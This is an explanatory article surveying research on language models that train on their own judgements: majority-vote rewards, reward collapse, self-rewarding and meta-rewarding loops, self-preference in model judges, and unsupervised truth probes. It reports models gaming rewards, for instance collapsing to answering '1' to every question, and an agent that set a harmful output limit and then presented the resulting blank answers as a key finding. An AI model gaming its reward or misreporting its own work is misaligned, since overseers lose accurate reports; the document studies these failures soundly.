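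Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and offer it as a reason the method works. But in this example, training makes 12 more likely and every other answer, including the correct one, less likely. A high share of accurate rewards therefore doesn't show that training is making the model more likely to answer correctly. The scatter of answers may still limit the harm, because an answer that wins with two votes out of ten could easily lose the next vote.

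The method helps less on problems the model is initially less able to solve. Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained a smaller model on each level separately. Its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest problems and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest.

### How the favourite answer takes over

An idealised version of the training takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose each round maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model, and let β be the weight of the penalty. The best new model multiplies the probability of each solution by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solutions with the majority answer have a reward of 1, so their probability grows by a factor of e^(1/β) before the rescaling. The others have a reward of 0 and are multiplied by 1. If p is the total probability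 of the majority answer, its new probability is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by about 2.72. If the favourite starts at 0.40 and its closest rival at 0.30, they change as follows:

| Round | Favourite | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct. The model soon gives the favourite nearly every time, even if the rival is right.

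He et al. prove that the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every round covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to p′. They need the second assumption because real training moves only part of the way to p′ in each round. If every round reached p′, the total probability of the other answers would eventually be multiplied by e^(−1/β) per round, a 63% cut when β = 1. They also trained a model on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 solutions per vote. The probabilities of the majority answers started at 7% to 15% and reached at least 98.5% within 50 steps.

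The assumption that the majority answer stays fixed is less secure in ordinary training, where each vote used eight solutions. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and a single rival 40% of the time, the rival wins 29% of such votes, with ties broken at random. Trained models also score higher than the original model's majority votes, so majority answers do change when a model learns from many problems together. The usual training runs also had no penalty term, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its speed.

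### Why strengthening old preferences can help

He and colleagues built on a theory of *sharpening*, which means moving a model's probability towards answers it already favours. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) begin by asking why a model's answers get better when it trains only on its own outputs, since this training cannot give it new information.

Their explanation is that some of what a model has learned is hard to extract. A model can easily calculate how probable a given solution is, but finding the most probable possible solution can take an impractical amount of computing. Training can do some of this searching in advance. In their experiments, sampling 50 solutions and keeping the most probable one often beat the standard shortcut of choosing the most likely next word at each step.

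This kind of sharpening requires *coverage*, which means the model must already give good solutions a reasonable probability. If it produces the best solution once in a thousand attempts, 50 attempts will include it only about 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid this requirement. But they assume that the solutions to which a model assigns the highest probability are useful, and this would be false for a model with confident misconceptions, however thoroughly it searched.

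### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on about 17,000 competition problems. At first, majority-vote rewards improved its scores on three other tests at least as much as rewards based on the true answers did. Then the scores fell while the reward kept rising, a pattern called *reward collapse*.

A model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* Their model improved for 400 to 600 training steps on the same collection of problems and then got worse. After 1,200 steps, it answered every question with a few meaningless words and a 1. For example, its whole response to a problem about perfect squares was "espionage" followed by a 1.

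The theorem from He and colleagues doesn't predict that a model will end up giving every problem the same answer. Suppose a model answers three problems correctly 60%, 50% and 20% of the time, and the correct answer is its most common answer to the first two. Its average accuracy is 43%. If the model converged to its most common answer on each problem, as the theorem predicts, accuracy would rise to 67% and stay there. The model can end up giving every problem the same answer only if training on one problem changes its answers to others.

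Training on single problems does look like sharpening. He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems and checked whether its most likely answer was right before and after. The result changed for only three problems, two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. These runs rewarded the model for assigning high probability to its own words rather than for agreeing with a vote, so they support the general idea of sharpening more than the theorem about voting.

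Different confidence rewards also fail in different ways. One reward multiplies the probabilities of all the words in a solution, which favours short solutions. If every word has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten words but less than 0.00003 for a hundred. The model trained with this reward learned to write very little. Rewards that average confidence over the words avoid this but encourage repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

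The model collapsed sooner when more of its solutions were counted in each vote. With 32 solutions per problem it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220, but with eight or fewer it did not collapse during one pass through the data. A larger vote identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, so training strengthens that answer more consistently. A penalty for moving away from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

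He and colleagues measured the time to collapse for seven models and found that those that lasted longer generally gained more from training on true answers. This test could help developers choose a model to train, since it used less than a fifth as much generated text as full training. It requires an answer key, because He and colleagues define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones. They nevertheless describe the test as needing no true answers.

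### Is collapse unavoidable?

He et al. conclude that rewards based on a model's confidence or the agreement among its answers always fail eventually, however carefully developers choose the settings. Their evidence for this is good in the case of majority voting. When they combined all the settings that had made training more stable, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

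One of their own rewards, *self-certainty*, is an exception. It measures how far the model's next-word predictions are from giving every word equal probability. It stayed stable whether the model wrote few or many solutions per problem, and it held up well under other changes that made the rest collapse, but it improved the model very little. He and colleagues' general argument for sharpening doesn't cover this reward, because a less probable solution can have higher self-certainty than a more probable one.

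Self-certainty remained stable but achieved little, so the experiments don't show that all such rewards collapse. It might have collapsed in a longer run, since the main comparison lasted for one pass through the data. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that, on large sets of problems, the rewards that produced substantial gains later lost them.

Small training sets are another exception. He et al. trained the model for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Repetition can't be the cause of the collapse, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest.

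### How a shared bias outgrows separate preferences

He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more exact account, in which the problems affect one another through a bias they share. Each problem has two possible answers, plus and minus, and the model's leaning on problem i is

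zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

Here zᵢ is the log-odds of answering plus on problem i, uᵢ is a preference specific to that problem, and v is the shared bias. λ sets how strongly the bias affects each problem. In a language model, v could be a tendency to give short answers or a particular number.

If the model answers plus with probability p and votes with three samples, the average push on its leaning is proportional to

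F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The push is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.60 and half have p = 0.40. The pushes are 0.048 and −0.048, so their effects on the shared bias cancel. If chance raises every p by 0.02, the pushes become 0.057 and −0.039. Their average is now positive, so it moves the shared bias further towards plus, which makes the next imbalance larger.

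The bias grows only while the model is undecided, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79. If the two groups start at 0.90 and 0.10 and chance raises both by 0.01, the pushes are 0.067 and −0.076. Their average is slightly negative, so it reduces the bias.

Training is therefore a race. Each problem's own preference grows only when that problem comes up, so with N problems it receives 1/N of the training. The shared bias receives a push from every problem. Doubling the number of problems doubles the time they take to become confident but doesn't slow the growth of the bias. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems,

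N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F₀)),

where δ is the size of the initial chance imbalance, F₀ is the push at the problems' initial confidence, and F* is the largest possible push, about 0.096. In Ding's simulations the numerator came out at about 2.6. If λ is 0.1 and the model starts out 62% sure of its favourite on each problem, the formula gives a critical number of about 510, and the simulations gave 536. If it starts out 75% sure, the critical number is about 10,000 by the formula and 8,740 in the simulations. Above 79%, the simulated models never collapsed.

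Ding then tested the idea on a small neural network that compares the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. The ordinary network collapsed more often as the number of problems grew. Ding changed the network so that swapping the two groups of digits always reversed its answer, which made a shared bias towards one answer impossible. That version never collapsed. When Ding put a shared bias back in, the network collapsed again, and it collapsed more often when the bias was stronger. This is good evidence that the bias causes collapse in this network.

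The formula was much less successful at predicting when the network would collapse. A more detailed prediction, based on measurements of the network before training, was right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. This is partly because λ is fixed in the theory, while training changes how strongly problems affect one another in a real network. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the theory explains the pattern in He and colleagues' results but does not yet predict their threshold, which is somewhere between 128 and 512.

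### What a rise in scores can prove

Improvement under a reward isn't enough to show that the reward is accurate, so the early gains don't establish that the model's votes are good judgements. Ding mentions experiments from 2025 by Rulin Shao and colleagues in which random rewards, which contain no judgement about the answers, also raised some models' scores.

He and colleagues obtained a similar result with majority answers that were nearly all wrong. They trained on 32 problems for which the original model's majority answer was incorrect. During training, the majority answer was correct on one or two problems at a few early steps, and on none after step 100. The model still improved on two other sets of competition problems. Since almost every majority answer it trained on was wrong, it cannot have improved by learning the correct answers to the training problems.

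The model may have learned to present its work better. Other researchers, cited by He and colleagues, attribute early gains to learning the expected answer format. Zuo and colleagues found that on the easiest MATH-500 problems, the average solution shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624 during training. Their program cut solutions off at 3,072 tokens, so a model that had learned to write shorter solutions would also have finished more of them. Such a gain is real and useful, but we learn little from it about whether the model can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

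To measure what the votes contribute, a researcher can train the same model with random rewards and compare. Suppose voting raises a score from 40% to 60%, and random rewards raise it from 40% to 55%. The votes then account for five of the 20 points. It also helps to test several model families, because a quirk of one could produce the whole effect. Zuo and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-8B rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, so the gains are not limited to Qwen models. This result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the accuracy of the votes.

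### Safeguards against collapse

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of voting error. A vote over a few samples can miss the model's most common answer by chance, as when the 40% answer beat the 60% answer in 29% of votes. The most common answer can also be wrong, and then even a vote over unlimited samples would select it. More samples reduce only the error from chance, just as averaging readings reduces only their scatter.

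Wang and colleagues state that the second error generally can't be identified without external supervision, and they aim their safeguard at the first. It makes more cautious changes on problems where the vote is unreliable. Across six tests and five models, it matched or beat the strongest existing voting method in 24 of 30 combinations. This usefully improves how the model uses its votes, but by design it doesn't detect a confident wrong majority.

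Other proposals try to use more of the information in the votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) treats an answer as correct only if it wins by a strict margin, and adds negative labels that steer the model away from some answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority label discards how the other answers were distributed. A vote of nine to seven produces the same label as a vote of sixteen to nothing, though it deserves less trust. Both ideas should reduce the damage from close votes. Neither can help when a model gives the same wrong answer sixteen times out of sixteen, because the extra information comes from the same model. Estimating graders' accuracy from their agreement has the same limit.

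Another approach stops the model from changing the standard it has to meet. Shafayat and colleagues collected the original model's majority answer to each problem once and used those answers as labels throughout training. The model did about as well as with fresh votes, and training was much more stable. Answering 1 to everything no longer earns the full reward, because the stored labels differ from problem to problem. But the labels still contain the original model's mistakes, which training cannot correct.

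*Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise either takes rewards from something other than the current model or compares answers across versions of the same question. The second method assumes that rewording a question doesn't change its answer, much as people training image classifiers assume that cropping a photograph doesn't change its subject. It can expose an answer that depends on how the question is worded. On its own, though, it would still fully reward a model that answers 1 to both versions.

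Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of the problems. One way they selected these was to take the problems on which the original model agreed with itself most, which required no true answers. The model trained on them did not collapse in three passes, and its scores were comparable to those from training on the whole set with true answers. This fits Ding's theory, in which problems the model answers confidently damp a shared bias. Selecting problems this way is safest when the model is more often correct where it is more confident, which can't be established from its votes alone.

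Ding proposes a bonus for keeping the pooled answers balanced between plus and minus, like the penalty that discouraged an image classifier from predicting some classes too often. In the simulations, a large enough bonus prevented collapse. In the small network, it kept the answers balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network had learned to divide the problems into two equal groups by some pattern unrelated to the sums. Checking whether the model gave the same answer to every problem would not have detected this failure.

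Some safeguards use an external standard. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of their problems, about 170, with correct answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. The model's scores on other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so a small answer key was enough to keep most of the gain. Stopping early limits how long the model trains on wrong majority answers but does not correct them.

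*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by using tools to check solutions, so the training label can differ from a popular wrong answer. If most solutions contain the same arithmetic error, running the calculation on a computer can expose it. But the check may miss the error if the solutions all misread the question in the same way, because the computer would then be running the wrong calculation. This kind of misreading is less likely on some tasks, such as the arithmetic puzzles on which He and colleagues had a model check its own solutions.

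## A language model as the judge of its own writing

A majority vote requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. A model asked for a letter of complaint will rarely write the same letter twice, so no version can win a vote. To train a model on open-ended writing, developers need a way to rate quality, and they can use the model itself as the judge.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024), an influential early paper, Yuan, Pang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 70B both to write replies and to grade them. They then used its grades to train it further.

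### Write, grade, train, repeat

The model's initial training depended on people. Yuan and colleagues trained it on 3,200 replies from Open Assistant, a public collection written and ranked by people. They also had a model grade other replies from the collection, and kept 1,630 of these evaluations as examples of good grading. They accepted an evaluation only if it ranked the replies in the same order as people had.

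The model trained on this material then began the loop. For each new request, it wrote four replies and graded each one out of 5 three times, with a short written justification. The rubric awards one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. A program averaged the grades and paired the best reply with the worst, dropping the pair if their averages were equal. Direct preference optimisation, the method that made traits grow in Roe and colleagues' experiment, then trained the model to favour the better-graded reply.

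Yuan and colleagues trained a second model on 3,964 pairs produced by the first, and a third on 6,942 pairs produced by the second. They count three iterations, but the first used only the starting data, so the model learned from its own grades twice.

The grades don't all have to be right, because random mistakes mostly cancel. A consistent bias does not cancel, and it can do harm even when the verdict is correct. Suppose the model adds 0.4 points to a reply's grade for every 100 words beyond the first 100:

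| Reply | True quality | Words | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 100 | 4.0 |
| B | 3.5 | 300 | 4.3 |
| C | 3.0 | 200 | 3.4 |
| D | 2.5 | 100 | 2.5 |

The program pairs B with D. B is better than D, so a test of the model's verdicts would count this one as correct. But the model learns from the pair to write 300 words instead of 100, and the training doesn't use A, the best reply.

### What outside judges found

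Yuan and colleagues measured the three models in several ways that did not rely on the model's own grades:

| Measure | First model | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Agreement with people's rankings of replies (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| School mathematics problems solved (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Science exam questions answered correctly (%) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
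| Average reply length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, but the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4, another language model, and different models share many errors. If GPT-4 also favours long replies, some of the gain comes from length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may be a factor.

In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the third model's reply 47.7% of the time and the second model's 12.5% of the time, and the rest were ties. Yuan and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and counted a tie if its verdict changed. This stops a preference for whichever reply comes first from deciding the winner, but it doesn't stop a preference for long replies, because changing the order doesn't change their length.

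The researchers also compared replies to 50 requests themselves, with three readers for each pair, without knowing which model had written which reply. As in GPT-4's comparisons, each later model had a larger advantage over a model trained only on the human replies. This is useful support, but 50 requests is a small sample, and human readers may also prefer longer replies.

Scores on the two tests with answer keys, in mathematics and science, fell slightly while the win rate doubled. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training requests had little to do with these skills, and conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. That seems right, since the model learned to write replies that readers preferred but did not get better at finding correct answers.

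The model's judging improved, mostly because of human data. Before training on the grading examples, its verdicts agreed with people's rankings on 65.1% of pairs. The examples raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of training on its own grades added three percentage points. The rubric mattered even more. When Yuan and colleagues gave the model a different rubric before it had trained on the grading examples, agreement was 26.6% instead of 65.1%.

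Yuan and colleagues also used an outside judge during training. Every 200 steps, they had Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, compare the latest replies with earlier ones to help decide when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues used a small answer key for the same purpose.

### Training the judge as well

Yuan and colleagues trained the model to write better replies, and any improvement in its grading was a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, the *meta-judge*, in which the same model compares two of its own evaluations and picks the more accurate one.

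The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller but newer model. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven replies to each request and graded each reply 11 times. To train the judge, the researchers chose the reply whose 11 grades varied most. The meta-judge compared the evaluations of that reply in pairs, and the researchers used its verdicts to rank them with a rating system like the one used for chess players. They then trained the model to favour the top evaluation over the bottom one.

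Choosing the replies with the most varied grades directs training at random errors. If all 11 evaluations overrate a reply by the same amount, the error is entirely bias, but the grades are identical, so the procedure is least likely to select that reply.

The researchers dealt with length separately, by treating replies with similar grades as equally good and choosing the shortest. In the last round, a reply counted as good if its grade fell in the top 40% of the range from worst to best. In the example above, the grades run from 2.5 to 4.3, so the cutoff is 3.58. A and B both qualify, so the program chooses A, which is shorter, and pairs it with D. The remedy works because people already knew that language models overrate long replies, which they could not have learned from the grades.

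The main measure was a win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length and again judged by a version of GPT-4. It rose from 22.9% to 25.5% after training on the human-filtered grading examples. Four more rounds of training raised it to 35.5% without judge training and 39.4% with it. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, the final scores were 27.3% without judge training and 29.1% with it, each with a margin of error of about two points. Judge training seems to help, but it accounts for a small part of the total gain.

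It is less clear that the model became a better judge. After two rounds, when each model picked the best and worst of seven replies, GPT-4 agreed with the trained judge's choice 61.6% of the time and with the untrained judge's 54.9%. After four rounds, the rates were nearly equal, at 64.5% and 64.4%. Agreement with human rankings also rose at first, but the gain did not last. The trained judge may have helped mainly by producing better pairs of replies in the early rounds.

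The meta-judge meanwhile developed biases. At first it chose the evaluation with the higher grade 63% of the time, and after one round of training it did so 98% of the time. As a result, the judge's average grade for the same kind of replies rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds, which left little room to distinguish a good reply from a better one. When two evaluations gave the same grade, the rate at which the meta-judge chose the first one it read also rose, from 48% to 88%.

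The researchers had tried to correct for order by presenting each pair in both orders and giving less weight to wins from the favoured position. For example, if the first evaluation won 60% of the time, a win from first place counted as 0.4 and a win from second place as 0.6. The bias still grew enough to hinder further improvement, and they trained the judge only in the first two rounds. Swapping the order couldn't have revealed the preference for high grades, since an evaluation has the same grade in either position.

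A model can't establish that its judgments are accurate by judging them itself. But using an outside judge doesn't guarantee better results. When the researchers used a larger, separately trained reward model, Starling-RM-34B, the win rate after one round was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when the model judged itself. They suspect that the outside judge favoured long replies.

### A guarantee about confidence

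*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives mathematical guarantees for self-rewarding and presents them as an explanation of results like Yuan and colleagues'. But it analyses a different procedure, in which the reward for a reply is its *log-probability*, the logarithm of the probability that the model would write it, and the model does not write an evaluation.

The two rewards can conflict. A model might be more likely to write that the capital of Australia is Sydney than that it is Canberra, yet identify the mistake when asked to grade the answer and justify the grade. A reward based on the written judgement could then correct the error, whereas one based on log-probability would reinforce it. Training on log-probability in this way is sharpening, since it shifts probability towards answers the model is already more likely to give.

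The guarantee concerns the model's most probable reply to each request, which Fu and colleagues call its optimal response. The chance that the final model gives this reply a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most roughly

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)],

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of pairs in each round and T is the number of rounds. κ₀ measures how unsure the model is at the start. To calculate it, one divides 1 by the probability of the top reply for each request, then averages the results. c is the lowest probability that the model gives to its top reply for any request in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top reply and the runner-up.

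The theorem assumes that c and γ are above zero, so the model must always have a clear favourite and some minimum confidence in it. It also assumes that training can reach the model that best balances reward against staying close to the previous version, and that the penalty for departing from that version is set suitably.

Neither the assumptions nor the conclusion of the guarantee concern whether the model's top reply is good. As n grows, the model becomes nearly certain of that reply, whether it gives Australia's capital as Canberra or Sydney. The model that learned to answer 1 to every question would satisfy the guarantee. So when Fu and colleagues write that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model, "poor" has to mean unsure rather than inaccurate.

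The formula also gives less support to repetition than they claim. Only the second term in the square brackets shrinks with more rounds. That term never exceeds the first, because c is the lowest confidence in any round, including the start, and κ₀ is an average over the starting model's replies, so κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c. Extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. Suppose the starting model gives its top reply a probability of 50% on half the requests and 1% on the rest, and its confidence never falls below 1%. Then κ₀ is 51, and the terms in the brackets add up to 10 + 7.1 = 17.1 after one round. More rounds can't bring that total below 10.

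For ordinary prose the bound is too loose to be useful. If the model gives each of the 100 words in its top reply a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of about 0.000027, and 1/√c is at least 194. With 10,000 pairs per round and γδ equal to 1, the bound is then at least 1.9, but a probability can never exceed 1 anyway. The theorem is more useful for short answers, for which c can be much larger.

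### When a model prefers its own answer

A model that judges its own work against someone else's may favour its own, which researchers call *self-preference*. This worries developers because they use language models to rank competing models as well as to train them. But a model may be right to prefer its own answers. If they are always better than a much weaker rival's, a perfect judge would always choose them too.

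Researchers therefore compare the judge's votes with an outside verdict on which answer is better. This can come from an answer key, from human raters or from a panel of other models. Suppose a judge's answers are better than a rival's on 70 of 100 questions. It votes for itself on 65 of those 70, and on 15 of the 30 where its answer is worse. It has voted for itself 80 times and deserved to 70 times, so its bias is 10 percentage points. In general,

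bias = (share of questions lost × self-votes on those) − (share won × rival-votes on those).

In the example this is 0.30 × 0.50 − 0.70 × 0.07, or about 0.15 − 0.05. The first term is unearned credit, and the second is merit the judge failed to recognise. The two partly cancel, so researchers measuring harmful self-preference look only at the unearned credit.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even this figure overstates the judge's self-preference. The 30 questions the judge lost were difficult for it, so it may not know which answer is better and may vote almost at random. A judge that tossed a coin would vote for itself on about 15 of the 30 even if it had no self-preference.

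To control for self-preference, researchers can take each question where the judge's own answer lost to a rival's, replace that answer with another model's answer that also lost to the same rival, and have the judge vote again. If the judge voted for its own answer on 15 of 30 questions and votes for the substitute on 14, self-preference can explain only one extra vote.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier papers with this control, using 16 models and nine datasets. Of the earlier examples of self-preference, 51% remained statistically significant. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured.

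Their results for one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, show how much the control can change the picture. The questions come from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, and a panel of three other models decided which replies were better. The table covers only requests where the judge's own reply was worse:

| Model size (parameters) | Average probability of voting for itself (%) | Excess over the substitute (points) |
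|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The smallest model looks the most self-preferring by the older measure. It picks its own reply half the time, but it picks the substitute just as often, so it is probably guessing. The largest model makes far fewer mistakes, but more than half of the undeserved credit it gives is specific to its own replies. In this family, larger models judge better overall but show more self-preference.

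The control is weaker if the substitute comes from a model that writes like the judge, because a preference for their shared style will raise both votes and cancel out in the subtraction. The panel may also share some of the judge's errors. A positive result is still informative, but it doesn't show that a model recognises its own writing, because the habits that shaped a reply may also lead the judge to favour it.

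The first column of figures matters more for a model that trains on its own grades. All the candidate replies are its own, so there is no other model's reply to treat unfairly. Whenever it prefers the worse reply, it trains on a wrong grade, whether the error came from self-preference or from not knowing which reply was better. The finding that most apparent self-preference is uncertainty therefore means that the judges favour their own writing less than they appeared to, but it doesn't make their grades any safer to train on.

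### Attempts to remove the preference

One proposed remedy is to have the judge reason step by step before it votes. Roytburg and colleagues tested this with their control and found only limited evidence that it reduces self-preference, despite earlier claims. Another is to disguise a reply by paraphrasing it or replacing words with synonyms. Roytburg and colleagues re-examined the reading-comprehension questions on which other researchers had tried this, and found that the excess was already below zero for two of the three judges without any disguise, so those two had no self-preference to remove.

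Better models may not help either. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

Models can also misjudge their work when they have no competing work to compare it with. An example comes from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and tests models on tasks from its own researchers' work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

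*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Rereading the results might not have corrected this, because blank answers could result from either the low limit or the models' inability to do the task. Rerunning the experiment with a higher limit would have distinguished the two explanations.

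## Choosing the labels that fit together best

When a model grades its replies one at a time, two of its grades can conflict and the conflict has no effect. Some methods instead use the coherence check to produce labels. They consider many judgements together and choose the set that fits together best.

### A statement and its opposite

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that searches for a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. This activity is the long list of numbers the model computes as it reads a text. CCS uses these numbers instead of what the model writes.

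For each yes-or-no question, a program makes two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activity after each. The texts differ in their last word, and only one is true. To remove the effect of the last word, the program subtracts the average activity for all the "Yes" texts from the activity for each one, and does the same for the "No" texts. It then trains a *probe*, a small formula that turns the activity into a number between 0 and 1, which people read as the probability that the text is true.

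The training uses no labels. If p₊ is the probe's value for the "Yes" text and p₋ its value for the "No" text, training minimises the average over all questions of

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The left-hand term is zero when the two values add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to every text, so the right-hand term rewards confidence. It is zero only if at least one of the values is zero. Both terms are needed, because a probe could make the right-hand term zero by giving 0 to both texts. Values of 0.9 and 0.2 produce a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for two values of 0.5 and 1 for two zeros.

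CCS was right 71.2% of the time across five models and ten sets of questions. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any tendency to favour one answer, gave 67.2%, and probes trained on true labels reached 83.7%.

The formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". If a probe has a perfect score, so does the same probe with its 0s and 1s swapped. Burns and colleagues scored both versions against the true answers and reported the better result. They also suggest using logic to decide. If "cats are mammals" and "cats are birds" fall into opposite groups, a statement joining them with "and" must be false, so the group it falls into is the false one.

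### What else adds up to one

Burns and colleagues expected few features of a model's activity besides truth to pass this test. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can pass it perfectly. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. This probe would pass because its values always add up to one and it is always confident, even though it has nothing to do with truth.

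The proof doesn't show which of these probes training will find. That depends on which feature is most prominent in the model's activity. The formula can rule out inconsistent probes, much as Regnault's comparisons ruled out mercury thermometers, but it can't distinguish between the consistent ones.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. CCS was good at telling positive reviews from negative ones when the texts were unaltered. They then added a sentence after each review saying that a character called Alice thought it was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The CCS probes now predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. Probes trained on true labels could still tell positive reviews from negative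 ones, so the model's activations still contained that information.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected whether the last word of the text matched the word in the sentence about Alice, rather than tracking an opinion.

In a subtler version, the model had to identify the topic of a text. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, although they classified other topics well. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so which answers a probe gave depended on chance.

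Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency rules will not solve the problem. Representing what different people believe helps a model predict what they write, and those beliefs can be consistent too. The test with "and" would not help either, since Alice presumably also thinks that cats are not both mammals and birds.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a stronger condition. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses a model that has only learned to predict text. It starts from unlabelled examples, such as solutions to mathematics problems that may be right or wrong, and looks for the set of labels with the highest score

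U = α × P − I.

P measures how well the labels predict one another. A program hides one label, shows the model all the other examples with their labels, and records the logarithm of the probability the model gives the hidden label. It does this for every label and adds up the results. P is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model can pick up.

I is the number of contradictions, such as when two different answers to the same problem are both labeled "correct", and α sets the balance between the terms. The penalty for contradictions matters because labels are also easy to predict if they are all the same. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty in a task that compared chatbot replies, the search almost always gave every example the same label.

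Two thousand examples with two possible labels each have 2²⁰⁰⁰ labellings, far too many to try. ICM searches among them as follows:

1. Label eight examples at random and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, or go back to an old one.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of all the others.
4. If this contradicts another label, try the permitted combinations for the two and keep the one with the highest score.
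5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T).
6. Lower T slightly and return to step 2.

With the usual settings, T starts at 10, and the search keeps a change that lowers the score by 2 82% of the time. After 2,000 steps, it keeps such a change 18% of the time. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from a poor start.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on the finished labels or showed them as worked examples. The table gives the percentage of new cases that the models judged correctly:

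| Task | CCS | ICM | Labels from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (true labels) |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (true labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person's label per pair) |
| Which blog post did a man write? | – | 79.7 | 80.5 (true labels) |

People judged the blog posts correctly only 60% of the time, so ICM brought out an ability that human labellers could not have taught. For the chatbot replies, the "correct" verdict was the majority opinion of four people, and ICM predicted it better than training on individual people's labels did.

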